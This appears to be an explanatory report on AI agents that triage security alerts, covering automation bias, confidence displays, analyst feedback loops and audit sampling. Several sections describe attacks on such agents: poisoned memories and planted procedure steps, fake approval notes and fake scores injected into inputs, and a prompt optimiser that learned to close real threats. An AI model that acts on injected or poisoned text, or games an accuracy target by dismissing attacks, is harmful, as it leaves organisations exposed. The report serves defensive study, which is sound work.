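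Other people switch more readily. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants also chose before seeing the AI's suggestion. When the suggestion was wrong, people with experience of AI switched to it 32.3% of the time, and people without experience switched 40.2% of the time.

Forcing functions have a mixed record. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reviews earlier research and finds that, in single decisions, they reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations do. But three such methods failed in an experiment where 373 participants judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that people often found the most effective methods frustrating or cumbersome. A tired analyst might enter a quick guess just to see the AI's answer.

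None of these experiments involved security analysts, so judging before seeing the AI's verdict is promising but still needs a trial in a SOC. A SOC that tries it should store the analyst's first judgement and send disagreements with the AI to a second person, instead of letting the first analyst silently adopt the AI's answer.

### Evidence that is quick to check

Explanations can make automation bias worse, because a fluent explanation may persuade people whether or not it is correct. In the experiment on changing people's minds, participants without AI experience who read a text explanation switched to the AI's answer almost as often when it was wrong (73.3% of the time) as when it was right (76.7%).

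Explanations are more useful when they make checking easy. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the task alone. These studies were not about security work either.

At the university SOC, the Companion's first reports gave the results of its lookups as text, and analysts were unwilling to use them even when they were correct. One analyst insisted on repeating every query by hand. The researchers then added automatic screenshots of the pages the Companion had consulted, which the model could not have invented because it could only write text. Analysts used the Companion for only three tickets in the four weeks before the change, and for 47.9% of the SOC's tickets in the last four weeks of the study. Of the reports written after the change, 90% kept at least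 some of the screenshots.

The screenshots convinced analysts to use the Companion, but Banstola and colleagues did not measure whether analysts caught more mistakes. The Companion also improved in other ways during those months. When the Companion misses an attack, a screenshot proves that a lookup happened, but not that it was sufficient. A new phishing domain may have a clean reputation because nobody has reported it yet, and a screenshot of that result could make the wrong verdict more convincing.

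A benign verdict is also harder to verify than a malicious one. An analyst can check a claim that an email links to a fake login page by looking at a safe copy of the page, but has to examine the whole email to check a claim that it contains nothing suspicious. A product could make this easier by listing what it checked, what it could not check, and which of its evidence the sender wrote. For example, an analyst who reads "the only reason for trusting this sender is the sender's own description" can assess the verdict faster than one who reads a paragraph about professional branding.

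### Better confidence displays

A product can also show how sure the AI is, so that analysts know which verdicts to check. The wording of an answer already has this effect. In *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, Tariq, Singh and colleagues (2025) had 34 people with varied backgrounds judge phishing emails and 24 cybersecurity researchers and students look for intrusions in network data. None of the 24 was a professional analyst. Each group worked alone and with an AI assistant.

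The assistants helped overall. Participants corrected 28 mistakes after talking to them, abandoned a correct answer for wrong advice eight times, and ignored correct advice 14 times. In the phishing task, participants were more likely to follow advice expressed with certainty, whether or not it was right. Certainty raised the estimated odds of following advice nearly fivefold, but the size of this effect is uncertain because each participant judged only three emails with help.

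*Beyond Predictions* (2025) found something similar outside security. People followed wrong advice more often when the AI was overconfident, and less often when its confidence matched its accuracy. This suggests that accurate confidence scores would help analysts, because a score such as "60% confident" gives them a reason to recheck the verdict.

The most specific proposal for SOCs has only been simulated. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, suggest showing a corrected probability that an alert is malicious, a label for uncertain cases, and a recommendation based on the cost of each kind of mistake. If missing an attack costs C_miss and investigating a false alarm costs C_false, an analyst should pass on an alert when its probability of being malicious is at least

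C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a miss does ten times as much harm as a false alarm, the threshold for investigating an alert is a 1/11 probability, or about 9%, that it is malicious. An alert that is probably harmless can therefore still deserve investigation.

Chowdhury and Tanvir applied this rule to a public collection of network traffic. With one detection model, missed attacks fell from 27,400 to 77, while false alarms rose from 12,034 to 18,007. With a second model, missed attacks fell from 23,693 to 2,286, while false alarms rose from 12,959 to 20,396. These results come from a simulation in which no analysts took part. It assumed that analysts without the new display would escalate alerts above 50%, and that analysts with it would follow the recommendation exactly. Most of the improvement could come from lowering the 50% threshold. The researchers have designed a test with 40 participants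 but have not yet run it.

Analysts may also remove the AI's stated uncertainty from reports. In the university SOC, they deleted the Companion's statements of uncertainty from 26 of the 108 reports before filing them. They often had good local reasons, but later readers would see a firm conclusion with no sign that the AI had expressed uncertainty.

Confidence displays are least useful against manipulation. The model calculates its confidence from the same email, log or file that the attacker wrote, so text that changes the verdict may also raise the confidence score. A score that is accurate for ordinary alerts can therefore be badly wrong for manipulated ones.

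### Replacing the human reviewer with an AI

Having a second AI check the first one's verdict would be cheaper than having people do it. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* describes a system in which one AI investigates an alert, another challenges its conclusion, and a third decides. The third has stricter instructions for closing an alert than for passing it on. It may close an alert only if evidence explains the activity as harmless or the alert contains nothing suspicious. Finding no related threats is not enough. This is a sensible precaution against careless dismissals, but a forged note saying that an administrator approved the activity would also provide a harmless explanation.

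AI reviewers can also defer to the evidence they receive. Liu and Gao tested this with models that examined code for security flaws. They used pairs of functions, each with a flawed version and a fixed version, and gave the models notes from an analysis tool. Some notes were false assurances that a missing safety check was present, or false alarms that an existing check was missing. The models could have disproved either kind by reading the code.

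False assurances did more damage than false alarms. In one comparison, the model deepseek-chat found 75% of the flawed functions when given true notes, but 64% when given false assurances about the same parts of the code. False alarms raised the share of fixed functions that the model correctly judged safe from 67% to 79%, apparently because it looked for the supposedly missing check and found it. It disputed false alarms in 80% of its answers but false assurances in only 28%.

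Liu and Gao then tested seven more models. On average, false assurances shifted verdicts towards "safe" by 16 percentage points more than false alarms shifted them towards "vulnerable" (95% interval 10 to 24). One of the seven was unaffected by either kind of false note, partly because it called almost everything vulnerable.

Deepseek-chat could check assurances but often didn't. When the researchers asked it to examine each claim separately, it rejected 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. Liu and Gao suggest that the model looks for a check when told it is missing, but stops looking when told it exists. An analyst who reads that an email contains no signs of phishing may also stop looking, although the phishing trial did not test this explanation.

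The remedies proposed for people had mixed results with AI. When deepseek-chat judged the code before seeing the notes, its accuracy under false assurances rose by only 5 points. Printing the line of code that contradicted a false note did not help. Telling the model to treat assurances as claims to verify raised accuracy by 18 points in the first experiment, but a repeat on new code produced a smaller gain that could have been due to chance.

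A separate checking step worked better. One call to the model checks every claim against the code, and a second call makes the judgement using a list of the claims that failed. On 300 new pairs of functions, deepseek-chat's accuracy under false assurances rose from 54% to 66%. A second model's accuracy rose from 78% to 84%, which may be chance. A SOC could adapt the method by having the reviewer check each reason for a benign verdict against the original records before seeing the verdict. This may be harder with logs, because refuting a forged approval requires records from outside the alert, whereas code usually contains the evidence needed to refute a false claim about it.

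An AI reviewer may also be better at removing mistakes than at finding omissions. *Malaika* (2026) describes a malware-analysis system in which an AI reviewer checks the draft report. When the researchers removed the reviewer, the system's reports contained more false claims about what the malware did, but also identified slightly more of the malware's real behaviour. The reviewer had deleted unsupported claims, along with a few correct ones, but had not found new evidence. Such a reviewer is therefore unlikely to find an attack that the first AI left out.

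## How analyst corrections change the product, and how they can be corrupted

When an analyst overrules an AI's verdict, the correction may affect one record or thousands of later verdicts, depending on what the product does with it. For example, if the AI flags a training company's newsletter as phishing and an analyst marks it harmless, the product could respond in any of four ways.

| What the product does | What changes | How to undo it |
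|---|---|---|
| Corrects the record | This alert, and any statistics that count it | Change the classification back |
| Stores a lesson | Later alerts that the AI considers similar | Delete the lesson, then recheck the alerts it helped to close |
| Rewrites the agent's instructions | Every later alert of that type | Restore the earlier instructions, then recheck |
| Retrains the model | Potentially everything the model does, for every customer who uses it | Return to an earlier model, or train again without the correction |

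Lessons and instructions are text, so a person can read them and remove a bad one, but retraining spreads the correction across the model's internal numbers, where nobody can find and delete it. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) found that an attacker who could only write prompts and rate the answers, as any user can, could change a model's behaviour with a few hundred ratings. The effect persisted when the training data also contained honest ratings, and ratings given in contrived situations changed the model's answers in ordinary ones.

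Products from the same vendor can treat feedback differently. Microsoft (2025) announced that feedback on its triage agent for insider-risk alerts goes to Microsoft and does not enter the agent's memory. Its agent for phishing alerts does store lessons from feedback. A SOC therefore needs to ask the vendor where feedback goes before relying on a feedback button.

### Teaching Microsoft's agent

Microsoft now calls its Phishing Triage Agent the Security Alert Triage Agent. It accepts lessons only about email and collaboration alerts, not about the cloud and identity alerts it also handles. Microsoft describes the process as follows:

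1. The analyst changes the alert's classification, to phishing or to not malicious.
2. The analyst writes a reason. An analyst who saves at this point creates a record for auditors, and the agent learns nothing.
3. To teach the agent, the analyst ticks a box and asks for an evaluation. The agent turns the reason into a lesson and displays it.
4. The software checks whether the feedback is relevant to the email and whether it conflicts with earlier feedback.
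5. The analyst saves the lesson to the agent's memory.

When a similar email arrives, the agent treats the lesson as supporting evidence that influences the verdict but doesn't dictate it. The preview matters because the agent may misread the analyst's reason. Microsoft gives the example of an analyst who writes that file-sharing emails should come only from "authorized providers". The agent cannot know who those are, so Microsoft advises naming the provider. On a general page about its security agents, Microsoft states that users get no summary of how an agent understood their feedback and no notice of conflicts, but that page appears to describe an earlier version.

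Neither check establishes whether a lesson is true. A false statement about the email on the screen is still relevant to that email, and the first lesson on a subject has no earlier lesson to conflict with. If that first lesson is wrong, the analyst who later submits a correct one gets the conflict warning.

Anyone with at least the agent's permissions can teach it, but only a Security Administrator can reject a lesson. An analyst who notices a mistake in their own lesson may need an administrator to remove it. Administrators have to reject lessons one at a time, which would be slow if an intruder had used a stolen account to store dozens. The procedure includes no second approver and no expiry date. Removing the agent deletes all of its lessons, good and bad.

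Most lessons will probably make the agent more lenient, because analysts mainly see the alerts it leaves open. In the earlier example of 1,000 reported emails, the agent left open 96 alerts about real attacks and 24 false alarms.

Some analyst corrections would also be wrong. In Bono's phishing trial, analysts who saw a correct malicious verdict still judged the email harmless 12% of the time, and they overturned 46% of the false malicious verdicts. At those rates, they would rightly clear about 11 of the 24 false alarms and wrongly clear about 12 of the 96 attacks, so roughly half of their changes from malicious to benign would be mistakes. The trial's rates are uncertain, and analysts may be more careful when they write a lesson than when they judge an email quickly. But turning every overruled verdict into a lesson would produce many false lessons.

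### A lesson about a trusted vendor

A lesson can also be true when an analyst writes it but become dangerous later. In an example on Microsoft's page about its security agents, an analyst tells the phishing agent that emails from hrtools.com come from the company's HR training vendor, and instructs it not to flag them unless a link leads to malware.

The lesson saves work as long as the vendor controls its own email, but an attacker could take over one of the vendor's mailboxes.

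| Email reported by an employee | What the lesson suggests | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A real course invitation | Benign | Benign |
| A forged email that only displays an hrtools.com address | Unclear, because the lesson does not mention sender authentication | Malicious |
| From the stolen mailbox, with a link to malware | Malicious, if the agent detects the malware | Malicious |
| From the stolen mailbox, with a link to a fake login page | Benign | Malicious |
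| From the stolen mailbox, asking staff to pay invoices into a new account | Benign | Malicious |

The exception for malware does not cover the last two emails, because neither contains any. Checking the sender would not help either, since the emails do come from the vendor's mail system. The agent might still notice the fake login page and give it more weight than the lesson, but Microsoft does not specify how much weight a lesson carries. If the agent follows the lesson, it closes an alert that an employee raised because something looked wrong.

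An attacker can exploit this trust without breaking into the vendor. If the vendor goes out of business and lets its domain lapse, someone else can register it, and the agent would still trust it. An attacker could also build trust in a new domain by sending harmless newsletters from it until an analyst gets tired of the false alarms and teaches the agent to accept them. In both cases, the analyst's corrections would have been right when they were made.

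Some of Microsoft's other examples are safer because they narrow the agent's trust. One requires any email sent in a benefits provider's name to come from a particular address. If the provider changes its address and nobody updates the lesson, the agent will flag real emails, and analysts will see the false alarms. Lessons that widen trust need more scrutiny because, when they go out of date, the agent dismisses attacks as harmless and nobody sees them.

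### Rewriting instructions from past decisions

REFINE, which Baidu researchers published in September 2026, uses analysts' recorded decisions to rewrite the agent's instructions, so it doesn't depend on analysts to write lessons. A language model reads 100 past alerts of one type, along with the analysts' decisions to dismiss or escalate them, and writes a first set of instructions. The agent applies these to batches of five alerts, with priority for those where it missed a threat. The model uses the errors to revise the instructions up to three times per batch. A version that catches every threat in the batch is then tested on all 100 alerts.

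To choose the final version, Chen and colleagues use this rule:

maximise Accuracy(S), subject to Recall(S) = 1.0

Here S is a version of the instructions. The rule considers only versions that catch every threat in the 100 alerts (a recall of 1.0) and picks the most accurate of them, which is the one that closes the most false alarms. If no version catches every threat, the alerts go to people.

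The rule affected the result of a run on alerts about stolen password data. One revision told the agent to trust software that met several conditions. Accuracy rose from 0.56 to 0.86, but the agent now missed two of the eight threats. A later version reached 0.94 and missed one. REFINE rejected both and chose a version with an accuracy of 0.91 and no misses.

The researchers then tested the chosen instructions on 150 later alerts of each type. The table gives averages over three runs. The shares of harmless alerts closed are calculated from the accuracy and recall that Chen and colleagues report.

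| Type of alert | Threats: past, later | Recall: past, later | Harmless alerts closed: past, later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing emails | 50, 66 | 1.000, 1.000 | 56%, 34% |
| Suspicious programs | 40, 60 | 1.000, 0.807 | 61%, 76% |
| Theft of password data | 8, 19 | 1.000, 1.000 | 90%, 47% |
| Malware contacting its operator | 9, 5 | 1.000, 1.000 | 99%, 98% |

On the later alerts about suspicious programs, recall fell to 0.807, so the agent missed about 12 of 60 threats. Chen and colleagues point out that two other methods of learning from the same decisions did worse, with recalls of 0.490 and 0.580. But the same language model with no learned instructions had a recall of 0.773, so REFINE caught only about two more threats than that model, and the other two methods caught fewer.

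In all four scenarios, one of those methods, GEPA, raised accuracy on the later alerts but lowered recall. It optimized for accuracy with no minimum recall, and it learned to close more alerts, including some that mattered.

REFINE's other large change was less harmful. For password theft, the share of harmless alerts it closed fell from 90% to 47%, mainly because 88% of the later harmless alerts came from programs that did not appear in the earlier ones. The agent passed most of these unfamiliar programs to analysts, which took up time but caused no missed threats.

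### What a perfect score on eight threats proves

The recall of 1.0 on past password-theft alerts is based on only eight threats. If the agent misses a share m of threats in the long run, its chance of catching n in a row is (1 − m)^n. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest miss rate compatible with a perfect score at 95% confidence:

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For eight threats, the limit m is 31%, so an agent that misses almost a third of such attacks could still catch all eight. For 40 threats, m is 7%.

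Even these limits are optimistic, because the formula assumes that nobody used the eight threats to choose the instructions, but REFINE chose its instructions because they caught those threats. Future attacks may also differ from past ones. For suspicious programs, the agent caught all 40 past threats, which would put the limit at 7%, but it missed 19% of the later ones.

Recall also depends on what counts as a threat, and REFINE counts whatever the analysts escalated. Suppose 50 of the 100 past alerts were real attacks, and the analysts wrongly dismissed five of them. A version of the instructions that catches the other 45 and closes those five gets a recall of 1.0, although its true recall is 0.9. A version that catches all 50 gets the same recall but lower accuracy, because the five count as false alarms. The rule therefore ranks the first version higher, even though it repeats the analysts'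 mistakes.

Some of those mistakes may have started with the AI, because analysts often accept its false benign verdicts. A product that learns from such decisions treats the AI's error as an expert's judgement. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the labels reflect only one organisation's standards, and they treat disagreement between analysts as a difference in standards. When analysts decided two similar alerts differently, REFINE prompts the model to find the detail that explains why. If the decisions differed only because one analyst was tired, the model may still find a plausible detail and turn it into a rule.

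REFINE also assumes that no attacker has manipulated the alerts, the analysts' decisions or the results of the agent's tools. These are the obvious first targets for an attacker who wants to influence what a product learns.

### Exploiting the choice of what to label

Analysts cannot label everything, so some systems select the items a model is likely to learn most from and ask analysts to label those. This method, called active learning, usually favours items that the model scores as uncertain or unusual. *Living-Off-The-Land Command Detection Using Active Learning* (Ongun, Tian and colleagues, 2021) applied it to commands that misuse tools already installed on Windows. The system started with ten labelled commands and added five per round. After 20 rounds, its combined score for precision and recall was 0.91, compared with 0.87 for random selection.

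Attackers can influence which items analysts are given to label by creating ones that look interesting. If analysts label 50 commands a week and an attacker fills 45 of those places with strange but harmless commands, only five remain for everything else. Ongun and colleagues recognise this risk but expect analysts to investigate the computer that produced the commands and probably discover the intruder. That is reasonable when the commands come from one computer, but less reassuring for emails, which an attacker can send from many addresses.

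The attack can work even if the analysts label every item correctly. In *Adversarial Learning* (Miller, Hu and colleagues, 2017), the attacker added one artificial item per round, placed where a simple classifier was least certain. When the classifier was learning to tell handwritten fives from sixes, the added items slowed its progress considerably. In a simpler test with two-dimensional data, the damage disappeared after about 15 labels. The attacker in these experiments had all the information the classifier had, which few outsiders would.

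Mixing two selection methods protected well against the attack. The system sometimes chose the most uncertain item and sometimes the one expected to improve the classifier most, so the attacker's items were no longer the only ones chosen. When there was no attack, mixing reduced accuracy only slightly. Purely random selection also resisted the attack, but the classifier learned less well from it when there was no attack. In a SOC, reserving some labelling time for randomly chosen alerts would have a similar effect.

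Correct labels can also mislead a model if an attacker controls the labelled content. *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (Miller, Xiang and Kesidis, 2019) describes an early attack on spam filters that learned from blacklisted senders. The attacker sent normal-looking messages from a blacklisted address. The filter labelled them as spam and learned to treat their ordinary words as signs of spam, which made it worse at distinguishing spam from legitimate mail.

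### Poisoned memory

A stored lesson is one kind of agent memory. Many general-purpose agents also save notes without being asked, and an outsider can sometimes influence what they save. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, identify four ways that text gets into memory:

- Material the agent reads, such as a web page, contains an instruction to remember something.
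- The agent has a standing instruction to save anything relevant, and decides that the material qualifies.
- The agent summarises a long session, and the attacker's text ends up in the summary.
- The agent turns a finished task into a reusable procedure, sometimes because a user corrected it, and includes a step that the attacker planted.

A poisoned memory needs to be stored only once, whereas ordinary prompt injection has to be present each time the agent reads something. Memory poisoning attacks on two general-purpose agents succeeded 50% of the time on average. Agents that saved and retrieved memories more readily were easier to poison. Defences against prompt injection gave incomplete protection because they look for instructions, and some of the planted text contained only false facts. In one of the agents, a step planted in a reusable procedure can also become more firmly established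 over time, because the agent revises its procedures after use and treats any step that ran without an error as confirmed.

Agents often act on false material in their memory. *MemPoison* (2026) tested ten agents that had no defences, and poisoned memories moved 55 to 67% of their answers to the attacker's target. With clean memories, the same agents completed 91 to 97% of their tasks correctly.

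Some published success rates exaggerate the danger. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) notes that a well-known attack placed its text in memory more than 95% of the time, but largely under idealised conditions. According to *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026), many earlier studies gave the attacker direct access to the memory or to the user's account, which an outsider would rarely have.

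Microsoft's triage agent is harder to corrupt than the agents in these experiments, because only an authorised person can save a lesson. An attacker's email might still influence a lesson, since the relevance check has to compare the analyst's reason with that email. The analyst's best protection is to read the preview carefully. However, all of a SOC's analysts share one memory, so one bad lesson can affect every analyst's alerts. Dash and colleagues excluded shared memory from their study.

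### False feedback and insiders

Systems that rewrite their own instructions depend heavily on the feedback they receive. In *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?*, Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1 improve a chatbot's instructions over 50 rounds, using scores for the chatbot's answers. They then measured how often the chatbot fulfilled harmful requests.

| What the attacker controlled | Harmful requests fulfilled at the start | Highest rate during rewriting |
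|---|---|---|
| Only the requests | 7% | 5% |
| The scores | 7% | 54% |
| The requests, with fake scores typed into them | 7% | 30% |
| The same, with the fake scores marked as suspect | 7% | 15% |

Harmful requests alone did no damage in this setup, partly because the scoring model seems to have rewarded safe answers as well as helpful ones. When the researchers scored answers for correctness instead, the rate rose to 27% without any tampering. The choice of goal was therefore itself a weakness, as it was for GEPA in the triage experiment.

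An attacker can type fake scores into a request without access to the scoring system. A SOC could face a similar attack if an alert contained text that looked like an analyst's decision to dismiss it. To prevent this, the product should store analysts' decisions separately from the alerts, where outsiders cannot write, and the model that rewrites the instructions should take decisions only from there.

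This does not protect against false decisions by authorised people. A malicious employee, or an intruder with an analyst's stolen password, can teach the agent to trust an accomplice's domain. One false correction may be enough, whereas the retraining attack in *LLM Hypnosis* took hundreds of ratings. Microsoft recommends limiting who may give feedback, to protect the memory from both malicious and mistaken updates. Honest mistakes are probably more common, and a list of authorised people does not prevent them.

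### Controls on stored corrections

Five controls would make the hrtools.com lesson safer, and each has a gap that another can partly fill.

| Control | Applied to the hrtools.com lesson | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow scope | Cover only course invitations that pass sender authentication, link only to hrtools.com and request no password or payment | The attacker puts a fake login page on the vendor's own website |
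| Expiry | End the lesson after 90 days or with the vendor's contract, whichever comes first | The vendor is hacked before then |
| Second approval | Have a colleague confirm the vendor's identity and the wording | Both people overlook the same problem |
| Replay | Run known attacks again with the lesson in memory | A new attack resembles none of the old ones |
| Rollback | Delete the lesson and recheck every alert it helped to close | The attack has already done its damage |

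Analysts using Microsoft's agent can narrow a lesson by writing conditions into it, as long as the agent accepts them. They would have to arrange expiry and second approval themselves, for example with a calendar reminder and a rule that nobody saves a lesson alone. A busy SOC could require second approval only for lessons that widen trust. The second person should judge the original email before reading the lesson. REFINE automates a form of narrow scoping. Its prompts forbid ready-made lists of trusted vendors or domains, and require any rule that resembles such a list to state when it applies and when it does not.

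A replay that uses only old attacks in their original form can make a lesson look safe when it isn't. If none of the SOC's past phishing emails came from hrtools.com, the agent would pass without the lesson being tested. Testers should take known phishing emails, change the sender to hrtools.com, and compare the agent's verdicts with and without the lesson. They should include fake login pages and payment requests, because the lesson's exception does not cover those. For agents that look up their own evidence, the test also needs the surrounding records. The benchmark in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* is a model for this. It replays 1,247 alerts from a four-day attack through a working search system, so the agent has to investigate each one.

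It is less obvious how long to keep old attacks in the replay set. REFINE rebuilds its set from recent alerts each time it revises the instructions. Chen and colleagues argue that old decisions would tie the agent to outdated standards. For example, an address that once needed investigation may be harmless now because the firewall blocks it. But attacks that have not occurred recently drop out of the set, so a new version of the instructions could miss them and still pass the test. A SOC could permanently keep attacks that would be malicious under any policy, such as fake login pages, and refresh the rest.

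A SOC often discovers a bad correction late, so it needs records that let it undo the correction. For each lesson, these should include the author, the original email, the agent's wording and the alerts in which the agent used it. Microsoft recommends similar records for its office assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot, and recommends checking each memory again before the assistant uses it. Rejecting a lesson in the triage agent stops the agent from using it again, but the alerts it helped to close stay closed until someone reopens them. If hrtools.com was hacked in March and the SOC finds out in June, it has three months of closed alerts to recheck. REFINE's instructions are about 4,000 to 8,000 tokens long, which makes them easier to inspect than a long list of accumulated rules, and the SOC can restore an earlier version. REFINE also has people check a sample of the alerts the agent closed,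 and a single missed threat triggers a new revision.

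## Missed attacks that no analyst sees

In many products, the AI closes whatever it judges benign, and analysts review only what it flags. Bono calls this the resolve-benign protocol. Under this protocol, analysts give feedback on false alarms but not on missed attacks, because they never see them.

Suppose employees report 10,000 emails, 12% of them malicious, to an AI with a precision and recall of 80%.

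| | Malicious | Harmless | Total | Reviewed by analysts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI flags | 960 | 240 | 1,200 | Yes |
| The AI closes | 240 | 8,560 | 8,800 | No |

Analysts who judged every flagged email correctly would report 240 false alarms and no misses. Their feedback would give the right precision, 80%. But recall calculated from the same feedback would be 100%, because the AI had flagged every attack the analysts confirmed.

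Now suppose attackers find wording that cuts the AI's recall to 40%. The AI flags 480 attacks and closes 720, so the analysts see half as many attacks as before. They would see the same queue if recall had stayed at 80% and attackers had sent half as many emails, but the AI would then have missed only 120 attacks. Feedback on flagged emails doesn't show which of these happened.

The product's own statistics may not help either. The statistics Microsoft lists for its triage agent are daily activity, the average time to triage an alert and the computing capacity used. None of these would show that the agent had started to miss more attacks.

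Unreviewed verdicts can also influence later ones. The software company Elastic describes a triage agent that looks up how analysts closed earlier alerts from the same detection rule. If they closed 48 of the last 50 as false alarms, the agent takes that into account. This is useful context if people made those decisions, but if the agent's own closures also counted, its unchecked verdicts would become evidence for closing the next alert. The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) found no formal, auditable way to feed outcomes back into detection without causing this kind of drift or giving attackers control over what the system ignores.

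### Apple tasting

Mathematicians have studied one-sided feedback since 1992 under the name "apple tasting". *Apple Tasting Revisited* (Grant and Leslie, 2021) describes someone in a packing plant who looks at apples one at a time and decides which to taste. Tasting keeps bad apples off the market but wastes good ones. The taster learns what bad apples look like only from the apples they taste. Checks for credit card fraud have the same structure, because a company must investigate a payment to learn immediately whether it is fraudulent.

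In the formal version, a learner predicts 1 (malicious) or 0 (harmless) for each item and sees the true label only after predicting 1. After a prediction of 0, the learner in *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026) records a star instead of a label. When Microsoft's agent judges an alert harmless, it records "False Positive", which looks like a confirmed answer. A SOC that wants to learn from its records should mark these alerts as unreviewed.

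Grant and Leslie give each outcome a cost. Closing a harmless item costs nothing and investigating one costs 1. Investigating a malicious item costs a, and missing one costs b, which is at least as much as a. If an item has probability p of being malicious, closing it costs b × p on average, and investigating it costs (1 − p) + a × p. Investigating is therefore cheaper when

p > 1/(1 + b − a)

With a = 1 and b = 10, it pays to investigate any item with more than a 10% chance of being malicious.

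The learner, however, has only an estimate of p. If it estimates 5% for a kind of email that is malicious 30% of the time, it closes every such email, gets no feedback and never corrects the estimate. The learner should therefore sometimes investigate items that don't seem worth investigating. Grant and Leslie use Thompson sampling, in which the learner randomly picks one set of probabilities that fits its data and acts as if it were true. Estimates based on little data vary more from one pick to the next, so the learner occasionally investigates items that it would normally close. *Active Imitation Learning with Noisy Guidance* (2020) uses another method, STAP, which checks a random selection of the items it would otherwise skip. The equivalent in a SOC is an audit sample, in which people check a random selection of the items the AI closed.

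Grant and Leslie prove that the extra loss from learning this way, compared with knowing the true probabilities from the start, grows roughly with the square root of the number of items. Handling four times as many items about doubles the total extra loss, so the loss per item about halves. But they assume that the signs of a malicious item never change and that every investigation gives the right answer. Attackers change their methods and analysts make mistakes, so a SOC has to keep checking.

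### The case for closing benign alerts

Microsoft reports that in most organisations more than 90% of reported emails are harmless. Reviewing them takes time that analysts could spend on real attacks, and Bono argues that these reviews would achieve little because analysts tend to agree with the AI's benign verdicts.

In the phishing trial, analysts who saw the AI's verdict probably spent an average of 1.8 minutes on a harmless email and 2.8 minutes on a malicious one. Bono's table labels these figures as seconds, but minutes are far more plausible for a task that involved opening several files. At that pace, analysts would need roughly 264 hours to review the 8,800 closed emails. They would find about 130 of the 240 missed attacks and wrongly flag about 1,200 harmless emails. They could review the 1,200 emails the AI flagged in about 56 hours and confirm about 845 attacks. They would find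 about 15 attacks per hour in the flagged emails, but at most one per hour in the closed emails.

This is a good argument against reviewing every closed email, but not against reviewing a sample. Analysts agreed with the AI's false benign verdicts partly because they could see them, and a SOC can hide the verdicts from the people checking the sample. The SOC can also use the sample to estimate how many attacks the AI missed among the emails that nobody checked. Without a sample, it has to assume that the AI's recall on the SOC's mail matches the vendor's figure. Bono's 80% matches what Microsoft measured on large random samples, so someone must have checked emails that the agent had cleared.

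### An audit of 300 closed emails

Of the 8,800 closed emails, 240 (2.7%) are malicious, so a random sample of 300 should contain about eight. The number that reviewers find depends on whether they see the AI's verdict. The table uses the error rates and times from the phishing trial.

| Reviewers | Missed attacks found, of 8 | Harmless emails flagged, of 292 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| See the AI's verdict | 4 | 41 | 9 hours |
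| Don't see it | 7 | 102 | 12 hours |

If the SOC accepted the unaided reviewers' judgements without checking them, it would conclude that more than a third of the closed emails were malicious. Someone therefore has to investigate the flagged emails more thoroughly before the SOC counts them as misses. Careful auditors might make fewer mistakes than the trial's analysts, who were paid partly for speed, but they would need more time.

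The sample is also small. If reviewers made no mistakes and found eight misses in 300 closed emails, the 95% interval for the miss rate among all closed emails would be 1.4% to 5.2%, or about 120 to 455 missed attacks. The AI's recall could then be from 68% to 89%. With 33 misses in a sample of 1,200, the interval would narrow to about 170 to 340 missed attacks.

If an audit of 300 emails finds no missed attacks, the miss rate could still be as high as about 1%, or about 88 missed attacks among the 8,800 emails. This assumes that the reviewers recognise every attack. If they see the AI's verdict and catch only 54% of attacks, as in the trial, the rate could be as high as 1.8%, or about 160 emails.

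Random audits are good at detecting a widespread problem. If manipulation cut the AI's recall to 40%, a sample of 300 closed emails would contain about 23 attacks instead of eight. But an audit will probably miss a few targeted emails. A single malicious email to the finance director has a 3.4% chance of being in the sample, and if an attacker sends five, there is an 84% chance that the sample includes none of them.

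Some companies already audit their AI this way. *Quality Assurance in Intezer's Autonomous SOC* (Tevet, 2025) reports that analysts at the security company Intezer review a random 5% of all alerts. In the email example, that would be 500 emails, including 440 closed ones with about 12 missed attacks. *AI Analyses in the SOC* (Bortoluzzi, 2026) describes the system at another security company, InfoGuard. Each week, software selects cases at random, with a higher share from critical groups, and reviewers complete a checklist for each case. The paper does not report how many missed attacks these reviews have found.

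InfoGuard borrows its approach from ISO 2859-1, a standard for inspecting manufactured goods. A factory that tests a sample of screws from each batch may test fewer after a run of good batches. InfoGuard likewise reduces its checks when quality stays high. This is risky in security because attackers can invent a new manipulation at any time, including just after the checks become less frequent. Sampling critical cases more often has a similar weakness if attackers can make their emails look unimportant. A SOC could limit both risks by setting a minimum audit rate for every group.

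### Planted attacks, second detectors and later incidents

A SOC can also plant known attacks in the live queue, for example 100 phishing emails with harmless links. The testers know which emails they planted, so they don't need reviewers to decide whether the AI was right. If the AI closes 20 of the 100, its miss rate for this kind of attack is probably between 13% and 29%. To find 20 missed attacks by random audit, the SOC would have to review about 730 closed emails.

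Testers can plant only the attacks they have thought of. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) measured how much this matters in a simulated network modelled on Google's published infrastructure. Canale trained a small triage model on examples that left out ten types of attack. The model wrongly closed 11% of alerts about familiar attacks but 36% of alerts about the new types. Further training by trial and reward raised both rates in all six runs, to 14–34% for familiar attacks and 43–86% for new ones. A SOC that planted only familiar attacks would have badly underestimated how much this model missed.

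A second detector can find attacks that the AI missed and help estimate how many it missed. Suppose the second detector identifies 600 malicious emails, and the AI had flagged 480 of them. If the two detectors make unrelated mistakes, the AI's recall is about 480/600, or 80%. But if both judge emails by their wording, they will tend to catch the same obvious attacks. The AI might then have flagged 570 of the 600, which suggests a recall of 95% even if the true figure is 80%. A second detector is therefore most useful if it relies on evidence that the sender didn't write, such as records of what happened on an employee's computer after they opened the email.

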